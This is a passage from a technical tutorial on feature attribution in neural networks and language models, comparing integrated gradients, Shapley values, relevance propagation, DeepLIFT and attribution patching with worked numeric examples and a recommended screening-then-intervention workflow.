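For C, whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5. This average combines the two results from intervening on C, that each input was sufficient to produce the output and that neither was necessary.

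The number of orders grows so fast with the number of inputs that exact calculation becomes impossible. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and even a single order takes 10,000 forward passes. Researchers therefore sample orders or use other approximations.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on C because its two inputs play the same role and change from the same baseline value to the same final value. They can disagree on other functions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3). Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. The paper calls a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

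The choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values depends on whether we want to change all the inputs gradually and together or replace them completely, one after another. Theorems showing that only one method satisfies a list of conditions don't settle it. The same paper proves that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that an average over several paths can also treat them equally, and Shapley values are such an average.

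### Recomputing with another baseline

Suppose we still evaluate C at (1, 1) but move the baseline from (0, 0) to (-1, 0). C equals -1 at the new baseline, so the difference to divide among the inputs is now 2.

The straight line passes through (-1 + 2α, α). The inputs sum to -1 + 3α along it, which reaches 1 at α = 2/3, so the average gradient is 2/3 for both inputs. Integrated gradients gives x1 a share of 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 and x2 a share of 0.67. For Shapley values, x1 adds 2 if it goes first and 1 if it goes second, while x2 adds 1 if it goes first and 0 if it goes second. The shares are therefore 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

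| Baseline | Difference | Integrated gradients (x1, x2) | Shapley values (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (-1, 0) | 2 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.5, 0.5 |

Both rows use the same network and input. Moving the baseline changed the total, made the inputs' shares unequal, and caused the two methods to give different results.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* advises choosing a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal of its own. The first condition isn't enough because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can make the network's score for "elephant" zero. Attributions measured from that picture would partly describe the microscope. For text, the paper replaces each word with a vector of zeros. This vector corresponds to no actual word, but the paper argues that it is a reasonable choice because training tends to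 give unimportant words short vectors.

The baseline for a language model's internal activations can come from a second prompt. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies both gradient methods this way, with the activation on one prompt as x_i and its value on a contrasting prompt as x'_i. The shares then divide the difference between the model's outputs on the two prompts, which is often easier to interpret than a difference from a zero baseline.

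### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It gives the target a relevance equal to its value, then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum. With the notation used earlier for layers, a common version called the ε-rule is

r_i = Σ_j [w_ji x_i / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))] · r_j,

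where r_j is the relevance of unit j, z_j is its sum including the bias, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

T has a relevance of 0.5 at x1 = 1.5. Its sum is also 0.5, with 1.5 from x1 and -1 from the bias. Ignoring ε, x1 therefore gets (1.5/0.5) × 0.5 = 1.5. The remaining -1 goes to the bias, which is not an input.

Gradient times input gives the same answer, and Ancona and colleagues prove that it always agrees with the ε-rule in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. They show that the ε-rule is gradient times input with the slope of each nonlinear function f replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that with sigmoids the ε-rule concentrated the relevance on a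 few inputs and gave no meaningful result.

The proof also means that the ε-rule doesn't avoid saturation in ReLU networks, although *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* says that LRP does. At (1, 1), the ε-rule gives both inputs of C a relevance of zero.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, does avoid it. Its basic rule replaces the slope with the average slope between the unit's baseline sum z' and its actual sum z, which is (f(z) - f(z'))/(z - z'). For T, the sum goes from -1 to 0.5 and the output from 0 to 0.5, so the average slope is 1/3 and x1 gets 0.5. For C, the average slope is 1/2 and each input gets 0.5.

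| Method | T at 1.5, baseline 0 | C at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.5 | 0 and 0 |
| LRP with the ε-rule | 1.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| True difference | 0.5 | 1 |

DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients here with a single backward pass, and Ancona and colleagues found it a good approximation in most of their tests. But its shares can depend on how a network computes a function as well as on which function it computes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares these two networks:

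ReLU(ReLU(x1) - 1 - ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 - 1) - ReLU(x2)).

They give the same output for every input, because both are zero whenever x1 is below 1. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives shares of 1.5 and -0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and -0.5 for the first and 2 and -1 for the second. Each pair sums to 1, the true difference in output, so checking the sum doesn't reveal that DeepLIFT treats identical functions differently. The paper makes the same objection to LRP, but whether the objection holds depends on how the rule treats biases. The ε-rule above gives 3 and -1 for both networks, so it is consistent, but its shares sum to 2 instead of 1.

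DeepLIFT can also lose completeness when a network multiplies activations together, as Ancona and colleagues show with ReLU(x1 - 1)·ReLU(x2). Attention blocks in language models multiply activations, so recent LRP variants such as AttnLRP use special backward rules for those operations. Comparing LRP results on language models therefore requires knowing which rules were used.

### Two ways to fill in missing inputs

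We can also compare an output with the average output over the data instead of the output at a single baseline. The shares then sum to f(x) - E[f(X)]. For T at x1 = 1.5, the sum is 0.5 - 0.083 = 0.417.

Shapley values require a definition of v(S), the output when we know only some of the inputs. The two common definitions both fill in the missing inputs with values from the data and average the resulting outputs. The conditional version draws those values only from examples that match the known inputs, while the marginal version draws them from all examples. Resample ablation involves the same choice.

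We evaluate T at x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 1.5, with the usual correlation of 0.8 between the inputs. T has no connection to x2.

| Known inputs | Conditional average of T | Marginal average of T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| x1 only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 only | 0.353 | 0.083 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Share of x1** | **0.282** | **0.417** |
| **Share of x2** | **0.135** | **0** |

The versions differ in one row. In the conditional version, if we know only that x2 is 1.5, the expected value of x1 is around 1.2, which raises the expected T by 0.27. x2 gets credit for this rise when it goes first and gets nothing when it goes second. Its average is 0.135, almost a third of the total, even though it has no effect on T. If x2 were 0.5 instead, its share would be -0.017, although T would still be 0.5.

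Janzing and colleagues use a simpler case, with two binary inputs that are always equal and a function that returns the first. When both are 1, the conditional version gives each input a share of 1/4, even though the function ignores the second. They argue that only the marginal version measures what the inputs do. Even if the quantities affect each other in the world, we can change one of the program's inputs and leave the rest alone. Averaging over the marginal distribution gives exactly the expected output after such an intervention. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) similarly concludes that conditional averaging introduces causal effects that do not exist.

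The original proposal for SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, defined them using conditional averages and approximated these with marginal averages. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal averages the right quantity already, and wrote partly to stop others from trying to bring them closer to the conditional ones.

The marginal version has its own drawback, which is that it runs the network on combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur. The second term of the earlier feature, T + 2·ReLU(x2 - x1 - 2), is almost always zero on the data. At (1.5, 1.5), the marginal version gives x1 a share of 0.22 and x2 a share of 0.20. Nearly half the credit goes to x2 because pairing x2 = 1.5 with random values of x1 switches the second term on in about 31 per cent of draws. The feature does depend on x2, so the credit isn't an error, but it reflects behaviour that almost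 never occurs on real inputs.

Conditional averages largely avoid such combinations, and they can also capture indirect influence, meaning the information that one input carries about others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over this kind of influence. An auditor may want a method that gives credit to an input the model doesn't use. If a lender removes a protected characteristic from its model but keeps inputs that reveal it, marginal values for that characteristic are zero by construction, but conditional values can show that predictions still vary with it.

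In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend both conditional and marginal values, for different purposes. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict whether a person would die within five years. The model did not use body mass index, but conditional values still gave it credit, while marginal values gave it none.

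In a second test, they took a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and set the features to their averages in each order. The predicted risk fell far more with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression, where a feature's marginal value is the amount the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average. The test confirms that marginal values are suited to the applicant's question, but not that they are better in general.

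The third test favoured the conditional version. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. But marginal values also improved with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so part of the conditional version's advantage came from compensating for useful genes that the first model had left out.

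Conditional values are also harder to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls them the standard in the field, but notes that the conditional distributions are usually unknown, so we have to estimate them. A bad estimate can determine the result, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns that conditional values are very sensitive to sparse data. Suppose we average only over recorded examples that match x2 exactly. With continuous measurements, the only match is usually the example we are explaining, so knowing x2 appears to determine T completely, and the shares become 0.21 each.

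The marginal version is better suited to measuring influence on a feature inside a network, with a check for unusual combinations of inputs. The conditional version measures information, as correlation does. The marginal version also gives a suppressor credit for its effect on the output, because in a linear model an input's marginal share is its weight times its distance from the mean.

### The impossibility theorem

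A share describes the whole change from the baseline to x, but people often use it to predict what will happen near x, such as whether raising an input a little would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better at this than random guessing. A method is linear if the shares for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of the two functions' shares. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

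A pair of functions of x1 shows why:

T = ReLU(x1 - 1) and G = ReLU(x1) - 2·ReLU(x1 - 1).

T and G both equal 0 at x1 = 0 and 0.5 at x1 = 1.5, but G rises to 1 in between and then falls. Since x1 is the only input, every complete method has to give it a share of 0.5 in both cases. However, raising x1 from 1.5 to 1.75 raises T to 0.75 and lowers G to 0.25.

Suppose someone sees only the share and has to say whether the output rises or falls with x1. Whatever rule they use, even a random one, they answer "rises" with some probability p. They are right with probability p for T and 1 - p for G, so their average accuracy over the two functions is always 1/2. With several inputs, we can add up functions of this kind, one for each input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then give each input the change in its own function, so the same problem arises for every input.

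The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain pairs like T and G, and the class of ReLU networks easily is. Second, the comparison with the baseline must extend beyond the neighbourhood whose behaviour we want to infer. If the baseline were 1.4 and we wanted to know how the output changes between 1.4 and 1.6, the difference from the baseline would give us information about that range.

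The shares are still correct, since both functions rose by 0.5 from the baseline. The result concerns what a share guarantees when we know nothing else about the model, not how often trained networks behave like G. In a nearly linear network, the share and the local response will usually agree. We can check whether they do by comparing the average gradient along the path with the gradient at x. Here the average is 0.33 for both functions, but the gradient at x is 1 for T and -1 for G. A large gap or a change of sign means the share is a poor guide to small changes.

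The gradient distinguishes T from G. It is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, though it fails in other ways over larger changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then running the model repeatedly on inputs relevant to it. Two forward passes are enough to find which direction a small change in x1 moves the output. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the negative result to detecting whether a model relies on a spurious input and to finding changes that would reverse a decision, so the same advice applies to those tasks.

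The theorem is about what can be inferred from a share, and it applies even when attribution methods agree. For T and G, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree exactly, but neither shows which way the output will move. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they predict the effect of a change. Sarpong and Commey instead take the theorem to mean that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. Disagreement is common. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

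One reply is to assign credit to groups of inputs instead of single inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves its own negative result for much simpler functions, with one group of correlated inputs, and shows that credit assigned to groups can represent functions that credit assigned to single inputs cannot. It criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, but they do recommend testing the model directly. Grouping helps when inputs act together, as in x1·x2, where the pair can receive the full credit of 1. It can't help with T and G, because each has only one input.

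Arora and colleagues learn an attribution instead of deriving it from axioms. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, scores each internal component of a language model. At each training step, it picks a random number k and mostly keeps the k components with the highest scores, while moving the others towards their values on a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the model's answer. The final scores rank the components by which to keep first.

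They argue that the theorem doesn't apply because adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged, so the scores don't have to sum to a particular total. They also note that Bilodeau and colleagues themselves call for "a method that directly optimizes the task". The first point exempts the method from the theorem but doesn't show that the method works. The second point is stronger, and the results support it. On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

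The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the rest and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, repeating this for different numbers of kept components. Keeping the whole model gives 1, so a score of 5.6 means that parts of the model often had a much stronger preference for the right answer than the whole did. Arora and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the metric and also report a measure based on how often the answer stays right. The learned order shows which components to keep for one task, but not whether slightly increasing one of them would raise or lower the output. Finding that out still requires making the change or computing the gradient.

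A separate limit concerns retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are collinear (carry nearly the same information), no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, and has nothing to do with sums. If x1 and x2 are nearly identical, one training run may produce a model that uses x1, and another may produce an equally accurate model that uses x2. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to reverse between them. Reporting a tie would be stable, but it would misdescribe each model. The result matters most to someone who wants to learn about the data from a model, since someone studying one fixed network can accept a ranking that applies only to that network.

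## Estimating many interventions from a few gradients

Activation patching measures a component's actual effect, but it takes a separate forward pass for each component. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so testing all of them on one prompt is easy. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one might want to test in a 70-billion-parameter model reading 1,024 tokens. Studies usually average over many prompts, which requires even more passes.

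Attribution patching replaces these interventions with first-order estimates. Suppose a component's activation is a on the prompt of interest and a' on a second prompt, and M is the target, such as the difference between two logits. The estimated effect of the patch is

(a' - a) · grad M(a).

One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a' for every component, and one backward pass from M gives every gradient, so three passes are enough to estimate the effect of intervening on each component. Apart from its sign, the formula is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline, so it has the same errors at thresholds and in flat regions.

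### Weak fit, saturated attention and cancellation

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared the estimates with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. They patched edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another's input. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531.

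They take the slope to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the weak correlation alone accounts for the low slope. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the estimates and the true effects had about the same spread. The evidence of overestimation is better for the most extreme edges. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activations for those edges towards their patched values, the effect grew ever more slowly, so a straight-line estimate from the starting point was too large.

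On two of three tasks, ranking edges by these estimates still recovered known circuits (the sets of components thought to carry out a task) better than a slower search that used real patches. Researchers had identified these circuits by hand in earlier work, so the result supports the ranking but provides little evidence about how accurate the estimates are.

Syed and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence, a common measure of how far the patched predictions are from the original ones, as the target. Before the patch, KL divergence is at its minimum value, zero, so its gradient is also zero and attribution patching estimates zero effect for every component.

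Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large true effects but small estimated ones, and found two common causes of these underestimates. One is saturated attention. An attention head computes a match value between the current word and each earlier word, then converts these values into weights that add up to 1. Suppose only one word's match value changes, and let z be that value relative to the other words' values. The word's weight is then 1/(1 + exp(-z)). At z = 6, the weight is 0.998 and its gradient is 0.0025. A patch that lowers z to -2 reduces the weight to 0.12, a change of -0.88, but the first-order estimate of the change is -8 × 0.0025 = -0.02.

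They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly under the patch and using the gradient only from the weights onwards. Doing this for all the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the match values, takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the target by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5 per cent, the estimate is 1 - 0.9975 = 0.0025, a twentieth of the true effect.

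To find such components, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the estimates and averages their absolute values, with a small adjustment for the number of layers. In a ten-layer model where a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect, GradDrop gives the component described above a score of 0.11, about twice the true effect. The score loses the sign but is large enough to put the component on a shortlist. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer. In an example with a 12-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement on attention components came from the attention repair.

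AtP\*, the version with both repairs, finds more of the important components, but it doesn't indicate how far off a particular estimate is.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that error with one more derivative. Writing δ for the change a' - a, Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) - M(a) = δ · grad M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to a. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. The correction adds the second, which accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation moves.

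The Hessian of a long activation vector would be too large to store, but we only need its product with δ. We compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ and differentiate the result, which gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ. The calculation takes one forward pass and two backward passes.

If M(a) = a³ and a patch changes a from 1 to 2, the true change in M is 8 - 1 = 7. The gradient at 1 is 3, so the first-order estimate is 3 × 1 = 3. The second derivative at 1 is 6, so the correction adds ½ × 6 × 1² = 3, for a corrected estimate of 6.

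The remaining error of 1 arises because the second derivative changes over the step δ. If the second derivative changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance, the error is at most L₃|δ|³/6. Here L₃ is 6 and the bound is exactly 1.

Splitting the patch into steps reduces the remainder. With two steps of 0.5, we apply the corrected formula at a = 1 and again at a = 1.5:

- from 1 to 1.5: 3 × 0.5 + ½ × 6 × 0.5² = 2.25
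- from 1.5 to 2: 6.75 × 0.5 + ½ × 9 × 0.5² = 4.5

The total is 6.75, so the error has fallen from 1 to 0.25. With K steps, each remainder shrinks by a factor of K³ and there are K of them, so the bound on the total error falls as 1/K². Five steps give 6.96.

The same quantities give a warning sign. The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

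R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |δ · grad M(a)|).

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. For the cubic, R = 6/(2 × 3) = 1, so the correction is as large as the estimate. The true error is 4, or 1.33 times the estimate. Zhang and Wang prove that R matches this relative error to within a margin that depends on the remainder, and in this example the margin is a third.

The second derivatives have to be taken through the whole downstream network, not just the component's own activation function. For example, if a unit passes its input through unchanged and a later layer cubes it, the unit has no curvature of its own, but the first-order estimate is still wrong. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the local curvature gave errors above 750 per cent.

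### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on five families of language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The target was the log-probability of the correct next word. They used three tasks:

- indirect object identification, the name-copying task from the self-repair experiments, with the names swapped in the second prompt
- greater-than, where the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to choose a later year
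- factual completion, where the second prompt replaces one word with a random one

For the main comparison, they averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, then divided by the range of the true effects. The table gives this error as a percentage for nine of their 14 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | First-order | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
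|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.41 | 0.62 | not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
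| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

According to the paper's text, one step cuts this error by 72 to 90 per cent on attention heads. Only one of the 14 combinations, Gemma-2-2B on greater-than, shows a cut that large. The median cut is about 26 per cent, and on Pythia-410M the error more than doubles after one step. The 72 to 90 per cent range matches separate results for the median error over all heads, which was only 4 to 7 per cent before correction. One step therefore works well on typical heads, but much less well on the heads with the largest effects, which are usually the ones we care about.

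The correction can still change which heads make a shortlist. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, but the estimate was doubtful according to its reliability score of 1.32. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.57 before and after.

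Zhang and Wang attribute the failure on Pythia-410M to patches so big that the remainder exceeds the correction. The attention weight from earlier shows how this can happen. If a patch lowers the match value from 2 to -6, the weight falls by 0.88, and the first-order estimate of -0.84 is nearly right. But the second derivative at the starting point is large, and multiplying it by half of 8² gives a correction of -2.56. The corrected estimate is a change of -3.40, which is impossible because the weight lies between 0 and 1. Using five steps instead gives an estimate of -0.91, close to the actual change.

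The factual tasks are harder to explain. Going from one step to five should shrink the remainder about 25-fold, but on Gemma-2-9B the error barely changed, from 56.97 to 56.93 per cent. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should also converge on the true effect as the number of steps grows. With ten steps, it left almost the same error as the five-step correction on each of the three factual tasks where both were tested. On Pythia-410M's indirect-object task, its error even rose slightly, from 17.26 per cent with ten steps to 18.47 with 35. Much of the remaining error in these cases probably has a cause other than too few steps, which the paper doesn't identify.

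### What the reliability score catches and misses

Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could identify estimates that were wrong by more than half, using 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. They report an AUC of 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70 per cent of the time. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 89 per cent of the bad estimates, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were bad.

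For every 1,000 components, this means about 400 were flagged, 144 of those were bad, and another 18 bad components were missed. The score did much better after excluding the quarter of components with the smallest activation changes, with an AUC above 0.97 in every model tested. The share of components flagged also varies between runs. Another experiment on the same model flagged only 7 per cent at the same threshold.

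A more serious problem is that the theory assumes a smooth target, but a ReLU has a kink. When x1 moves from 1.5 to 0, the first-order estimate of the change in T = ReLU(x1 - 1) is three times the true change. The second derivative is 0 on both sides of the kink, so the correction and the score are both 0, even though a score of 0 should indicate the most reliable estimate.

| Change | True effect | First-order | One step | Five steps | Score |
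|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a³, from a = 1 to 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 6.96 | 1 |
| Attention weight, match value from 6 to -2 | -0.88 | -0.02 | -0.10 | -0.92 | 4.0 |
| Attention weight, match value from 2 to -6 | -0.88 | -0.84 | -3.40 | -0.91 | 3.0 |
| T, x1 from 1.5 to 0 | -0.5 | -1.5 | -1.5 | -0.6 | 0 |
| T, x1 from 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | undefined |

The two attention rows have similar scores, but one is a correct warning and the other is a false alarm. In the last row, the score is zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang flag any estimate of exactly zero, which is the right decision here, although the one-step correction is also zero.

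Taking several steps helps with T only because it recomputes the gradient along the way. The error then falls roughly in proportion to 1/K, more slowly than for a smooth function.

Most current language models use smooth activation functions, but a smooth function with a sharp bend causes the same problem. Suppose we replace T with ln(1 + exp(10(x1 - 1)))/10, which follows T closely but has no kink. The estimate is then -1.49, while the true value is -0.50, and the score is only 0.05.

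Kinks matter most when the target is itself an SAE feature, because SAE encoders usually have a threshold. Zhang and Wang tested SAE features in GPT-2 as sources, with the next-word prediction as the target, and their estimates had a correlation above 0.999 with the true effects even before correction. That result doesn't carry over to the influence of one feature on another, where the target's threshold lies on the path.

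### When an exact patch takes less compute

The score's numerator is the one-step correction, so computing the score already gives the correction. Flagging therefore saves work only if the next step takes more compute, such as a five-step correction or a real intervention.

For a single component, the real intervention takes less compute than a Hessian-vector product, because it needs one forward pass rather than a forward pass and two backward passes. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both approaches on Gemma-2-9B. On the indirect-object task, the five-step correction took 169 seconds per layer for 256 neurons, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly took 125 seconds. Two of the three also co-wrote the paper that proposed the correction, so they had no obvious reason to make it look slow.

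Zhang and Wang recommend the correction for models with 8 billion parameters or more because integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task. But they patched every head in those models to measure the true effects, so exact patching was feasible in the same experiments.

A Hessian-vector product could save compute if it covered many components at once. Zhang and Wang describe changing all the components together and reading off each one's part of the result, but each part then includes interactions with the other components. For example, if M = x1·x2 and both inputs move from 1 to 2, patching x1 alone raises M by 1, which the first-order estimate gets exactly right. The joint calculation adds 0.5 for the interaction with x2 and gives 1.5.

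Multiplying each component's change by a random sign makes the interactions cancel on average, but it adds noise. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues varied all 1,152 heads together and found that the interactions for a typical head were 77 times as large as its own curvature. Reducing the noise to the size of that curvature would take about 6,000 random draws per prompt, while patching every head exactly takes 1,152 forward passes. The second-order analysis is therefore more useful for understanding why attribution patching fails than for routinely correcting the estimates for individual components.

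### Alternatives that keep the cost low

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, change the backward pass instead of adding a second derivative. Their method multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation in place of the gradient:

(a' - a) · ρ,

where ρ comes from a backward pass with modified rules. The rules hold certain quantities constant, including the attention weights and the number that each normalisation layer divides by. Like attribution patching, RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

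Normalisation shows why this can help. RMSNorm turns (5, 0) into (1.41, 0) and (0, 5) into (0, 1.41), so replacing the first vector with the second lowers the output's first coordinate by 1.41 and raises its second by 1.41. The gradient at (5, 0) predicts the increase correctly but predicts no decrease, because it is zero along the vector's own direction. Treating the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient gives both changes exactly, because the two vectors have the same length. If the patch changed the length, this estimate would also be wrong.

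Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The largest reported gain was for the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with the true effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Gains were smaller for attention outputs, possibly in part because holding the attention weights constant leaves out a component's effect on where later heads attend.

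RelP also identified SAE features involved in subject-verb agreement in a 70-million-parameter model. The resulting circuits preserved the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found with ten-step integrated gradients, which took several times the compute.

These results support using RelP to rank components, but a correlation doesn't test the size of the estimates, since doubling all of them would leave it unchanged. RelP also doesn't correct for kinks, since its estimate for T is -1.5, the same as the gradient's.

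GIM (Edin et al., 2026) changes the backward pass through attention. When a patch lowers one word's attention weight, the other weights rise to compensate, so if the other words carry the same information, the output barely changes. GIM removes this compensation from the gradient.

Zhang and Wang got mixed results with GIM. On 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, it lowered the error on attention heads from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent. In their main comparison, it was significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, with an error of 54.71 per cent against 18.07 on the GPT-2 indirect-object task. They note that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits, which may explain the difference. The effect of actually patching a single component includes the compensation, so a method that removes the compensation can estimate that effect less accurately and still identify components that matter together.

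Guided-AP, from Zhang and colleagues, corrects gradient-based estimates using errors measured with real patches, without changing the gradient itself. On a single prompt, many components' errors tend to have the same sign, so the method patches a small sample of components exactly and adds their median error to the estimates for the remaining components. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40, it adds 0.03, whereas the mean would be 0.11 because of the one extreme value.

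In the main experiments, Guided-AP used 256 exact measurements per layer. It measured 64 components, spread evenly from the smallest estimates to the largest, to find the median error, and used the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same compute entirely on the largest estimates. The sample used to find the median has to be representative, because when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the top-ranked components instead, the result was worse than applying no shift in eight of nine settings.

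However, both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The shift mainly improves estimates for the many components with smaller effects, so it is more useful for describing a whole layer than for picking out the most important neurons.

Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct the component's estimated average effect on new prompts. On factual completion, this lowered the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent in two models without any exact measurements on the new prompts. On the indirect-object task, it raised the error by 52 per cent in one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B. The calibration had measured each component mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and Zhang and colleagues think the errors on those prompts were not typical. Where the correction helps, they project that it must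 be used on about 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves as much computation as the calibration used.

### From screening to intervention

If there are only a few hundred components, it is simpler to patch them all. For larger numbers, the evidence supports working in the following order.

1. Screen every component with attribution patching or RelP, using a logit difference as the target. Compute both the signed and the absolute average over prompts. Use the attention repair for queries and keys.

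2. Flag the estimates that may be wrong. One option that takes little extra compute is to run a second backward pass, on the other prompt, and multiply its gradient by the same change in activation. For T, the two estimates are -1.5 and 0, a disagreement that the reliability score misses. Also flag any estimate of exactly zero, and any path that crosses an SAE threshold. The comparison still fails if both ends are flat. For an attention weight whose match value falls from 6 to -6, both estimates are -0.03, and the true change is almost -1.

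3. Correct the estimates only where one calculation improves many of them. A median shift from a representative sample is worthwhile if the sizes of the smaller effects matter. Check it on a few components that weren't in the sample. For a single doubtful component, skip the correction and patch it.

4. Intervene on the shortlist, starting with the largest estimates and including the flagged components. Report the measured effects, and use the estimates only to explain how the shortlist was chosen.

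The shortlist can miss components whose effects were underestimated, so some interventions should test components left off it. If none of 60 chosen at random from these has an effect above a given size, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the rest do. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, that could still mean about 700 neurons with effects above that size. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch all the components in a random subset of the remainder at once, which tests far more of them per forward pass. Effects within a subset can cancel, so it helps to draw many different subsets.

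## Comparing correlation scores with intervention effects in language models

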